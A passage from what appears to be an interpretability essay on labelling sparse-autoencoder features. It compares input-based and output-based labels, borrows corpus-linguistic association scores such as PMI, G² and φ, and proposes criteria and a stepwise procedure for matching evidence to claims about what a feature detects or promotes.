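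To test the toolkit, the developers mixed documents with known correlations, including Croatian text full of emojis and baseball rules explained in slang, into a set of ordinary documents. Ten planted texts in 1,000 were enough for the toolkit to find the pairs. For comparison, they split a corpus of 10,000 texts into ten batches and asked a language model to list correlations in each. When 1% of the texts were planted, the model found the baseball pattern in all ten batches but the Croatian one in only one. At 0.2%, it found neither.

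Normalised PMI is as vulnerable to noise with features as it is with words. If 1,000 features were each active in just one of 5,000 documents, about 100 pairs would share a document by chance, and every one would score 1. A minimum count would remove these pairs. The developers also checked pairs from real text by writing new labels for both features and having a language model look for each property in the documents. When they recalculated the scores from these judgments, the pairs generally scored higher than those a language model had proposed, while most randomly chosen pairs scored low.

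The most useful result came from the data used to train Tulu-3, a chat model. An association score linked features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) in the prompts to a feature for "hope" in the answers. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's creators had requested as part of a format. The developers then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. It had, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and it sometimes used the phrase in answers to coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did.

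Other researchers use different scores for the same purpose, each related to one that linguists use. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups features by mutual information over all four cells of the table, divided by √(H₁H₂), where H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each feature's activity is. Mutual information is G² divided by twice the number of observations, which removes the effect of corpus size. The paper links the top 1% of pairs and finds 814 clusters of at least four features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses the φ coefficient, whose square is chi-square divided by the number of observations.

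| Score | powerful cudgels | most powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised PMI | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| φ | 0.038 | 0.044 |

The three scores differ for the familiar pair of phrases, though the last two are close. All three give the top score of 1 to two features that are each active only once, in the same place. The highest possible φ also depends on how different the two frequencies are. If one feature is active on 1% of tokens and another on 0.01%, φ can't exceed about 0.1, even if the rarer feature is never active without the other. *MetaSAEs* reports that φ reaches only about 0.13 among some 209 million pairs of features, but some of those pairs could still include a feature that is almost never active without the other.

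The toolkit compares two collections of documents by calculating the share of documents in each where a feature is active, then subtracting one share from the other. This difference is Delta P, which favours common features. A rise from 50% to 60% scores ten times as high as a rise from 1% to 2%, even though the second rise doubles the share. With this score, the toolkit found that Grok-4 invites further interaction more often than nine other models. When a language model checked the answers, the difference was 46 percentage points.

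For some questions the choice of score hardly matters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) looked for features in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct that were associated with reasoning text rather than other text, and ranked them by three scores. These were the ratio of how often a feature is active in each kind of text (the closest to PMI), the standardised difference in its average values, and how well its value separates the two kinds. The three top-100 lists overlapped heavily. In each list, individual tokens or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of the features, and the paper found no genuine reasoning features.

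## How often do the two kinds of evidence agree?

A feature's token list might not match its activating examples even if researchers removed every effect of frequency from the list. To find out how often the two match, researchers can write a label from one kind of evidence and test it on the other side of the feature, or they can write a label from each kind and compare the labels.

### Testing each label on both sides

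Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for 12,160 features: 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B, 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Each feature got one label from its activating examples, one from vocabulary projection and one from token change.

Their input test is the lenient one already described, which compares sentences written from the label with unrelated ones. In their output test, the researchers steer the model by holding the feature at a fixed value while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens. They do this at four values, which gives twelve texts, and make two more sets of twelve by steering random features. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets best fits the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

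They chose the four values by how much each one changes the model's predictions, because pushing a feature too hard ruins the text. At a higher setting, a feature for buying things made the model write "purchase" over and over. At the settings they used, a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions" produced a complaint about an invasion of worms in a barn. Two of the four values are negative, so half the texts in each set come from pushing the feature the other way and may be unrelated to the label.

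Each cell below gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. "State" means SAE features from the residual stream, and "MLP" means SAE features from the MLP layers.

| Label written from | Gemma-2 2B, state | Gemma-2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1 8B, state | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
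| Projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Labels from activating examples score higher on the input test than both kinds of output-based label in every column, by 6 to 30 percentage points. In three more groups, from GPT-2 small and Llama's MLP layers, they score 19 to 36 points higher.

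On the output test, output-based labels have a much smaller and less regular advantage than Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. They write that these labels often win by margins similar to those on the input test, but the largest margin is 9 points, and for Llama's state features the labels from activating examples beat those from projection by nearly 8. Across all seven groups, output-based labels win 10 of 14 comparisons, several of them by less than the uncertainty of two or three points in each score.

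The scores also need a correction for guessing. If the judge recognises the right set for some features and guesses for the rest, a score of 49.2% means that it recognised the set for 24% of features, 56.5% means 35%, and 66.9%, the best result for Gemma's state features, means about half. For Gemma's MLP features, the judge does no better than guessing when given labels from activating examples. With labels from projection, it recognises only 6% on the same assumption.

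The chance level on the input test is higher for neurons than for SAE features. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so a meaningless label would nearly always fail. A neuron is almost never zero, so a meaningless label would pass about half the time. The neurons' 85.6% is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the 56.6% for Gemma's state features.

For the neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested labels from Transluce, a research group that writes several labels from activating examples and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity. These labels raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output score only from 36.9% to 39.0%.

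### Why do combined labels do better?

Combining the two kinds of evidence gives the best score on both tests for each group of SAE features in the table. This improvement can't come only from each kind supplying what the other lacks. For GPT-2 small's MLP features, labels from activating examples pass the input test 39.7% of the time and labels from projection 6.3%, so accepting either label would give at most 46%. A label written from the pooled evidence passes 51.2% of the time.

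The explainer model may interpret the passages better when it is also given the tokens. A simpler possible explanation is that the pooled labels are longer, since they cover both what triggers the feature and what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label is more likely to produce at least one sentence with an activating token. An equally long label written from activating examples alone would have been a useful control.

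For some features, the token lists are nearly as good a guide to the inputs as activating examples are. Labels written from both token lists pass the input test for 53.1% of Gemma's state features, compared with 56.6% for labels written from activating examples, and the researchers estimate that the lists take about a hundredth of the computation. For the same model's MLP features, the figures are 24.3% and 50.4%. The gap may be smaller for state features because their lists can partly repeat the token the model has just read.

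Six graduate students also rated labels for 100 of Gemma's features. They too preferred activating examples for describing inputs, projection for describing outputs, and a combination of the two methods for describing both. Projection did slightly worse on outputs than the automated test had suggested.

### One hundred pairs of labels

A label based on one side of a feature can fail on the other because the two sides differ in meaning or because the label is poor. To check for differences in meaning, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers, and compared by hand each feature's label from activating examples with its label from projection.

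| Relation | Share | Label from activating examples | Label from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and drama | Dramatic, horror and suspenseful narratives |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| More abstract on the output side | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
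| Unrelated | 13% | Notable locations, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, lists the tokens for the second row, which make it easier to understand. The feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and it promotes "week", "day" and "year". So it helps the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". As with "trade war", the promoted words are collocates of the activating ones.

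The result in the last row may be partly due to a bad label. Token change gave the same feature a label about the word "general". If the projection list also consisted mainly of forms of that word, the explainer model had little basis for a theme of self-reflection.

The comparison covers only features whose labels passed both tests. That leaves out a large share of all features, and probably a larger share of those whose two sides are unrelated, so 13% may be too low for features in general. The filter is also weak for the MLP half of the sample. If 37.2% of labels pass the output test and a third would pass by chance, about five in six passes are luck. With only 100 features, the shares are uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way.

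### An agent that labels both ends

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) seeks to explain how a feature's input and output sides are related. Its system, DAFI, is a language model agent that chooses its own tests and revises its answers for up to ten rounds. For each feature, DAFI writes a label for what activates the feature, a label for what the feature promotes, and an explanation of how the two connect, each of which is scored separately.

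The input score tests a label on sentences that fit it and sentences that narrowly miss it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting sentences that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't, so it is low if either share is low. This test is stricter than a comparison with unrelated sentences. For example, DAFI's label for a feature about adding things had to exclude "extra" and "supplementary".

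For the output score, DAFI amplifies the feature in a context where it is already active and lists the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A judge marks the tokens that match the label. Then

score = (rise of matching tokens − fall of matching tokens) / total rise of listed tokens

The subtraction penalises labels so broad that they also cover tokens the feature suppresses. For the third score, a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the connection.

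| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Connection | Tokens used per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

SAGE, another agent, labels only the input side. Claude Code is a general coding agent that Liu and colleagues gave the same tools and goals.

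DAFI has a large lead over token change, but it receives its scores after each round and keeps its best attempt, while token change produces one label without feedback. On a larger set of 250 features, DAFI's first attempts averaged 32.5%, not far above token change, and its final attempts averaged 69.5%. When the output score is low, DAFI may also change the prompts or widen the list of tokens, so a higher score can come from a better label or from a list that is easier to describe.

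Other judges mostly agreed with the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same pass or fail verdict as the original judge for 87% of output labels and 80% of connections. Two of the researchers rated 40 connections without seeing the scores. One researcher's pass decisions matched the system's for 95% of the connections, and the other's matched for 92.5%.

### Does the output score favour rare tokens?

DAFI's output score doesn't account for how likely a token was to begin with. In the earlier invented example, a feature adds 5 to the logit of token A, which is very improbable, and 2 to the logit of token B, which gains nearly all the probability the feature moves. If the list contained only these two tokens, a label that fits only A would score 5/7, or 71%, and pass the 50% threshold, while a label that fits only B would score 29% and fail. If each token were weighted by its gain in probability instead,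 the label for B would score over 99.9%.

In practice, the choice of tokens probably matters more than the weights, because the top 30 tokens of a real list may have fairly similar logit changes. That choice has the same weakness as any ranking by logit effect. Logit changes also have no natural zero, so adding 10 to both would reduce the first label's score from 71% to 56% without changing the odds of A over B.

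Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test doesn't have this problem, because its judge reads text the model wrote. At the stronger of their two settings, the invented feature would be at less than twice its ordinary value, and the model would write B more than a quarter of the time and A less than once in a thousand. A label about A could therefore pass DAFI's test and fail theirs, while a label about B could fail DAFI's and pass theirs.

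The formula can favor rare tokens, but nobody has shown by how much. Liu and colleagues don't report how frequent the listed tokens are. Their examples include "Puglia" and "Kauai" but also "King", "load" and "Code".

### Is it 41% or 29%?

Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output labels of the 215 features, out of 250, that passed both tests. The labels matched in meaning for 29.3% of these features. For another 63.7%, the researchers saw a link between two distinct concepts, which they call a shift. For the remaining 7%, they found no supported connection.

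A feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" counts as equivalent. One that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" counts as a shift. A feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" has no supported connection between the two.

The hand comparison of 100 features found 41% similar, so 59% were not. The gap between 59% and 70.7% is smaller than the headline figures suggest. If the true shares were the same, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in twenty with samples this small.

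There are also good reasons for the shares to differ. Half of the 100 features came from MLP layers, while all of DAFI's came from the state at five layers. The hand comparison used tokens from projection, while DAFI used tokens from interventions in contexts where the feature was active. According to Liu and colleagues, projection in early layers often returns the tokens that activated the feature, which would make the two labels look more alike.

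The categories don't match either. DAFI's classifier, a language model whose decisions the researchers reviewed, was instructed not to treat a broad shared topic as equivalence. If a feature responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended", "enacted" and "statutes", the classifier counts it as a shift, but someone sorting labels by hand could easily call its input and output labels similar. The distinction is hard to make even with the instructions, since the two researchers who independently labelled 40 features chose the same relation for only 70% of them.

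I would put more weight on the rough agreement between the studies than on either percentage.

Both samples suggest that about a third of the features whose labels pass on both sides have the same meaning on both.

Neither study measured how often labels would seem related by chance, which a corpus linguist would want to know first. DAFI classifies as a shift a feature that responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", on the grounds that isolation evokes negative feelings. That may be right, but a language model can find a link between many pairs of lists. To get an expected rate to compare with the 63.7%, one could pair each input label with the output label of a different feature and count how many of those pairs the classifier classifies as shifts.

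### Do good labels pick out useful features?

People often choose features for steering by their labels, and most labels come from activating examples. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that several input-based label scores correlate negatively with a score based on intervening on the feature. The features easiest to describe from their inputs may therefore tend to have effects that are harder to describe, which is a reason for caution when choosing features by label.

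Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of single features. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Their interpretability score measures how well a judge can use labels to predict which new passages activate the features. They scored steering with the method from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. A judge rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

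The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the better labels also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 among those with about 520 features active per token, though each of these two correlations comes from only 15 SAEs.

The intended concept in this test is the feature's label, which comes from its activating examples. A low steering score can therefore mean either that the feature has little useful effect or that it has a clear effect the label doesn't describe.

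Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose choosing features by their effect on the output. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, it takes a feature's top projected tokens and calculates

P = (1 − best rank among the tokens / vocabulary size) × highest probability among the tokens

with and without the feature amplified. The output score is the difference between the two values of P. (It has nothing in common with DAFI's output score except the name.)

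This score takes base rates into account. A feature whose list contained only token A would score about 0.00001 at its ordinary value, while one whose list contained B would score about 0.11. Selecting by this score should therefore remove many features whose lists consist of tokens the model would almost never write.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with one of their own, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the probability of the model's most likely next token. Their method does not use the label or the token list. The highest possible steering score is 2.

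| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They describe their method as 52.52% better than the output score. That figure is the difference between the two methods' average gains over no selection, about 128% and 75%. Their method's scores in the table are about 30% higher on average. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so part of the gain may come from that choice.

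After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. But their interpretability score still covers the whole SAE rather than only the selected features. The result shows that an SAE's average label quality doesn't predict how well its best features steer, but not whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one from the same SAE.

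Liu and colleagues tested the output score of Arad and colleagues on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B and found no benefit. They measured the average steering score as they kept larger and larger shares of the features. By this measure, selection by a judge that read DAFI's labels and scores did 23% better than no selection and 30.5% better than the output score, so the output score did slightly worse than no selection.

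Liu and colleagues suggest that model size may be part of the reason, since Arad and colleagues reported their gains on Gemma-2-9B. Size can't be the whole reason, because Wang and colleagues found a gain of about 75% on Gemma-2-2B. The two studies used different SAEs and different layers, 12 and 20. Liu and colleagues also found that the rule for choosing how strongly to steer made a large difference. On the same generated texts, Arad and colleagues' rule gave an average score of 0.105 and AxBench's rule gave 0.140.

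## Which evidence should be trusted for which claim?

A label such as "war" can stand for three different claims about a feature. The first is that the feature detects war, so it is active when a text is about war and mostly inactive otherwise. The second is that the feature promotes "war", so the model becomes more likely to write the word when the feature's value rises. The third is that the model writes Y because the text contained X and the feature responded to X. A short label rarely specifies which claim its author means, and evidence for one claim can be nearly worthless for another.

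### Three claims and what would refute them

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects X | Active passages from the whole range of values, new passages with X, and near misses without it | The feature is often inactive where X is present, or often active where X is absent |
| The feature promotes Y | Changes in the output when researchers raise, lower or remove the feature | Y gains no more than equally rare tokens do, or no more than it gains from a comparable feature |
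| The model uses the feature to turn X into Y | Removing the feature from text with X, and switching it on in text without X | Y stays as likely without the feature |

Activating examples can't support the second claim. A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, found that neurons labeled by an earlier automated pipeline lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. The second claim also needs to specify whether the feature promotes or suppresses a concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't distinguish between the two, so a label from their token lists could describe either.

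The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. A feature may respond to "Hong" and raise the probability of "Kong" a little, while another feature causes nearly all of the increase. To test the claim, researchers could take a passage with X, change X slightly so that the feature no longer activates, and check that Y becomes less likely. Then they would restore the feature's earlier value without changing the text back. If Y recovers most of its lost probability, the feature carries the information from X to Y. If Y hardly recovers, some other part of the model carries it.

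The agent DAFI's third score comes close to testing this claim, but it is a judge's rating of evidence from an amplified feature. Amplifying a feature shows what it can do, but not how much the model depends on it at its ordinary value. Removing the feature tests dependence better, although a null result is hard to interpret because other features may have the same effect.

### Eight criteria

The eight criteria below are a proposal. Each responds to a failure researchers have already run into, but nobody has tested them as a set.

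| Criterion | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Match the evidence to the claim | "Business competition" and "war" describe the same feature, and each misleads readers about the other side |
| Report strength and amount of evidence separately | PMI ranks "powerful cudgels" first on two occurrences, while G² hides the difference between "sealynx" and "roads" |
| Compare each token with others of equal frequency | Long rows in the unembedding matrix can fill a list with fragments |
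| Report both directions of prediction | "Estoppel" always activates the invented legal feature but accounts for 0.3% of its activity |
| Check the spread over documents, and a second corpus | One BERT neuron seemed to have a different meaning in each of three datasets |
| Sample below the top activations, and try near misses | Arabic script makes up 98% of one feature's strong activity but 25% of its weakest |
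| Confirm projected effects by intervening where the feature is active | In four models, projection found only one to three of the 25 tokens that steering moved up most |
| Trust projection less in early layers | Later layers change what an early feature contributes |

The collocates of "bucket" show why a co-occurrence count alone isn't enough. When Evert ranked them in the BNC by PMI, the first four were "fourteen-record", "ten-record", "multi-record" and "two-record". With a minimum of five co-occurrences, the list began with "single-record", "randomize", "slop", "spade" and "mop". "Single-record" and "randomize" probably come from a few texts about databases, where a bucket is a place to store records. "Single-record" occurs only eight times in the whole corpus, but five of those are near "bucket", which is enough to meet the minimum. Counting documents as well would probably show that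 the pair is confined to a few texts.

The strength and the amount of evidence are also separate when a label is tested on passages. If a label fits all of five randomly chosen active passages, it could still be wrong for up to 45% of the feature's active passages, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 14% if the label fits 20 out of 20, and to 5% if it fits 59 out of 59. Reporting "20 out of 20" instead of "100%" shows readers how many passages were checked as well as what share of them fit.

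Intervention doesn't remove the need for the frequency comparison, and researchers should report probabilities before and after as well as changes in logits.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels from projection did worse on their output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones, so there is no obvious layer at which to start trusting projection. A projection list from an early layer can still supply guesses to test by intervention.

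### An ordered procedure

The steps run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a researcher can stop once the claim at issue has failed.

1. Write down the claim and its purpose. Someone who wants to find passages about fraud needs the first claim, someone who wants to steer a model needs the second, and someone who wants to explain a particular answer needs the third.
2. Collect active passages from two corpora, with at most one passage per document. Take some from the top and more at random from the whole active range. Write an input label from half of them.
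3. Test that label on the other half, on new passages that fit it and on near misses. Report how often the label is right when the feature is active, how often the feature is active when the label applies, and how many documents each figure comes from.
4. Project the feature's direction and compare each token's score with those of equally frequent tokens. Write an output label without looking at the passages.
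5. Remove the feature at positions where it is active. Record the probabilities of the listed tokens and of whichever tokens change most, then repeat with a matched feature.
6. If both labels pass, test the connection by changing the text and restoring the feature.
7. Report a result for each claim, including any claim for which no label passed.

Steps 2 and 4 keep the two labels separate because agreement between them is evidence only if the person or model that wrote one label hadn't seen the material for the other. Labels written from pooled evidence did best in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, so pooling may well give the best final wording.

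For step 2, Liu and colleagues offer a useful supplement to corpus text. Their agent can put every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record the feature's value. Each token gets one trial, so common tokens have no advantage, and the method can find activating tokens that are missing from the available examples. It needs 0.59 million token positions per feature, compared with 4.72 million for a pass through their corpus. DAFI's final input score was 88.5% when it started from these trials alone and 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. The trials will miss many features that need a longer context, unless the agent changes the template.

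### The business-and-war feature

For the first claim, the label to test is "business competition". The most useful near misses would each lack one part of it: a company's annual results (business without competition), a chess tournament (competition without business) and an account of a battle. If chess activates the feature, "business" is too narrow. One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, "culture war", already suggests it might be.

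For the second claim, the direction of prediction matters more than rare-token bias, which is a minor concern because "war" is a common word. Even if the feature reliably raises "war", most occurrences of the word are probably about armed conflict, where the feature may be inactive. Someone who switched it off to stop a model from discussing wars would then have chosen the wrong feature.

The published description doesn't include the numbers needed for the third claim, so these are invented. In 100 passages about rival firms that end in "price", the model gives "war" an average probability of 40%. Removing the feature lowers this to 15%, while removing a matched feature lowers it to 39%. When the researchers rewrite the passages so that the firms no longer compete, the probability of "war" falls to 2%. Switching the feature back on in the rewritten passages raises it to 21%. The feature therefore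 accounts for about half of the difference between the two sets of passages, and the rest comes from elsewhere in the model.

With results like these, a fair label would be "responds to business competition and raises 'war'", with a note that the model has other ways to produce the word. If removing the feature had left "war" at 40%, the first half of the label would stand, but the second half would need a note that the feature can promote "war" when amplified, though nobody has shown that the model relies on it.

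### A list of rare fragments

Suppose another feature, from layer 5 of a 24-layer model, has a projected list that begins "ilib", "vre", "ozyg", "uffic" and "eper". Its five strongest passages are all cake recipes, and an explainer model given only those would probably label it "baking".

Twenty random active passages, each from a different document, suggest a different label. Nine are recipes, eight are instructions for furniture or software, and three have nothing obvious in common. In all seventeen recipes and instructions, the active token is a step number. The researcher changes the label to "step numbers in instructions" and tests it on fresh passages, because the old ones informed the choice. The first claim passes because the label fits 18 of 20 new active passages, the feature is active in 16 of 20 new sets of instructions, and only one of ten near misses, such as numbered league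 tables, activates it.

The top fragment has a projected score of 4.3. The 5,000 tokens of similar rarity average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the fragment is 3.5 standard deviations above their average. If their scores follow a bell curve, about one token in 5,000 would score that high by chance. Because the average is close to zero, the feature doesn't raise rare tokens as a group. An average of 2 would have suggested something like a token frequency neuron. The researcher should also check whether the fragments share a first letter or some other spelling pattern, as they do for some features near the end of Gemma 2 2B.

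Since this is an early layer, the output might still change in ways that projection can't show. The researcher removes the feature at 100 step numbers. No fragment's probability changes by more than one in a million, the tokens that change most differ from passage to passage, and the total shift is no larger than for a matched feature. (Had the full stop become less likely every time, the feature would have earned an output label that appears nowhere on its list.)

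These results give the feature an input label but no output label, and they don't test the third claim. The feature may still influence attention in later layers, but testing that would require a different experiment.

### When the evidence conflicts

Some evidence seems to conflict only because it supports different claims. One feature in DAFI responds to "progress" and promotes "whilst" and "enquiry". Its label for what it responds to and its label for what it promotes both passed their tests, so the feature can keep both, with the connection between them marked as unsupported.

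If projection and intervention give conflicting evidence about a feature's effect on the output, researchers should trust the intervention, provided they ran it where the feature is active and at values it normally reaches. If the passages that activate the feature most strongly differ in kind from those that activate it more weakly, the label can give the range, such as "strongest on cake recipes, also active on other numbered steps". If two corpora support different labels, the label should name the corpus it holds for until someone finds a description that covers both.

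Conflicts can also come from the explainer model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that their output-based labels are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A researcher should rerun the explainer with another prompt and check that the two labels still disagree before treating the disagreement as real.

A feature should be left unlabeled if its best candidate label does no better than one taken from another feature. This comparison is needed because people and language models see themes easily, as annotators did in BERT's random directions. The reason for leaving a feature unlabeled should also be recorded. If only four passages in ten million tokens were active, someone should look at more text, whereas the lack of a common pattern in 200 passages is a finding about the feature.

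### A pipeline from November 2026

Current practice already includes several of these precautions. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model in which each layer has 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. They trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of three layers. To label a feature, they give GPT-5.5 the feature's five strongest contexts, five random contexts in which it is active, the tokens that, according to projection, it most promotes and most suppresses (ten of each), and the depth of its layer.

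Zhuo and colleagues added the random contexts because the strongest ones were often so alike that the explainer described their surface wording. In their prompt, they warn that logit effects can be noisy, especially in earlier layers. They reserve the form "Say X" for features that mainly promote a token, so readers can see the second claim in the label itself. They also allow the answer "Uninterpretable" and state that "Forced labels are worse than honest abstention."

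The main difference from the procedure above is that each feature gets one label, preferably two to six words long. If the contexts and the tokens diverge, the explainer's instructions are to "take the clearer signal" and not to force both into one explanation. For the business-and-war feature, that would probably produce either "business competition" or "Say war" and leave out the other half of the feature.

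The confidence rating has a similar problem. "High" requires both the contexts and the logit effect to be coherent, and a label with only one clear source gets "Medium". The feature for step numbers could therefore never get above "Medium", however many passages confirmed its input label. The instructions about depth also conflict. One part of the prompt advises caution about logit effects in early layers, but another instructs the explainer to let the logit effect override what the layer's depth would suggest, so an early feature whose list is coherent by chance could get an output label.

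The explainer receives no token frequencies, near misses or results from interventions, but Zhuo and colleagues correct for base rates at a later stage. They combine the labels of up to 2,000 features into a word cloud for each expert and ask a model to name what the expert does. They tell the model that words such as "code" and "text" are common to many experts, and ask for words "that would be surprising in a random expert". This instruction is a verbal version of inverse document frequency. A similar instruction, along with the relevant frequencies, could accompany each feature's token list.

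Their purpose makes some shortcuts reasonable. If a few hundred of the 2,000 labels are wrong in unrelated ways, the word cloud for a Java and Android programming expert will still be about Java and Android. Errors from a shared bias wouldn't average out. Scale also matters, because labelling 2,000 features for each of 128 experts means up to 256,000 features, or about 190 billion tokens at DAFI's rate per feature. It would be more realistic to label all the features with a method that uses fewer tokens, run the full procedure on a few hundred chosen at random, and publish the share of labels that passed for each claim.

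### Can the explainer model discount odd tokens itself?

A capable explainer model may recognise "anooga" as part of "Chattanooga" and ignore it, which would make the frequency corrections unnecessary. This objection has some merit, especially when the prompt lets the model abstain.

But discounting fragments doesn't recover the informative tokens further down the ranking. If nine of the ten listed tokens are fragments, the explainer model has only one left to use. The list also doesn't show how much the feature raises other tokens of the same frequency. And explainer models sometimes over-interpret the tokens they are given, as the summary about jazz and critical awareness showed.

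Researchers could find out how much this matters by giving the same explainer the raw list and a corrected one for each feature, then testing both resulting labels by intervention. If the scores are equal, they can leave the correction out of the labelling step, but they would still need it for any token lists they publish for people to read.

### If no score wins everywhere, why have criteria?

Corpus linguists have looked hard for a best association score. In *Lexical Association Measures*, Pecina (2008) compared 82 scores on four sets of word pairs that people had sorted into collocations and non-collocations. Three sets were Czech and covered idioms, names, technical terms and stock phrases. The fourth was Swedish and contained only verb-noun combinations like "make a decision". The table gives the ranks of some familiar scores on one Czech set and the Swedish set, where 1 is best.

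| Score | Rank on Czech pairs | Rank on Swedish pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds ratio minus an allowance for chance | 2 | 74 |
| Chi-square | 7 | 80 |
| PMI | 16 | 63 |
| G² | 49 | 10 |
| t | 70 | 3 |
| Plain frequency | 80 | 7 |

The order nearly reverses, though small differences in rank mean little because the top sixteen scores on the Czech set were almost tied. Pecina had removed Czech pairs that occurred five times or fewer but kept the rare Swedish ones, which probably hurt PMI on the Swedish set. The rare pairs can't explain the whole reversal, because t remained among the best Swedish scores after he removed them. He concluded that he couldn't recommend any one score for every task, but that a researcher can use a hand-labelled sample to find out which works for a particular task.

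The score in the first row of the table has a bearing on the second criterion. Pecina and Schlesinger (2006), in *Combining Association Measures for Collocation Extraction*, give its formula, where a is the pair's own cell in the contingency table, d is the cell for neither word, and b and c are the other two:

score = ln(ad / bc) − 3.29 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The square root is the standard error of the log odds ratio, so the score subtracts more when the counts are small. "Powerful cudgels" falls from 10.3 to 6.3, while "most powerful" falls only from 5.4 to 5.1. The score combines strength of association and amount of evidence in one number, and its results were excellent on Czech phrases but poor on Swedish verbs. Reporting strength and amount of evidence separately lets readers weigh them for their own purpose.

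Pecina's results count against any universal ranking of tokens, but not against choosing a ranking to suit its purpose. A list for steering should favour tokens that the model will write more often, while a list for finding a theme can include rarer ones. The choice of list doesn't change what would refute a claim. If removing a feature never makes Y less likely, the model doesn't need the feature to produce Y, however high the association score.

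Combining scores worked better than choosing one. A small neural network that took all 82 scores as input raised the average precision, a measure of how high the collocations rank, from 67% to 81% on the Czech set in the table and from 19% to 36% on the Swedish one. On the Czech set, it reached 95% of its best result with 15% of the training data, or about 1,300 labelled pairs. It might also work to run the demanding procedure on about a thousand features, then train a model to predict which other labels would pass from evidence that is easier to collect.

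This plan depends on people agreeing about the right answers. Pecina and Schlesinger had three trained linguists sort the Czech pairs into types of collocation, and their agreement was poor, with kappa values of 0.29 to 0.49 (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to between 0.52 and 0.58 when only the choice between collocation and non-collocation counted. Judging whether a feature's label sounds right is probably just as subjective. But researchers can measure whether Y becomes less likely when the feature is removed, once they have agreed which tokens count as Y.

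### Does association amount to meaning?

Even a well-tested association may not show what a word or feature means. Linguists have debated this in work on "semantic prosody", the attitude a word takes on from the words it usually appears with. The standard example is "cause". The nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "damage" and "pain", but people rate the word as neutral on its own.

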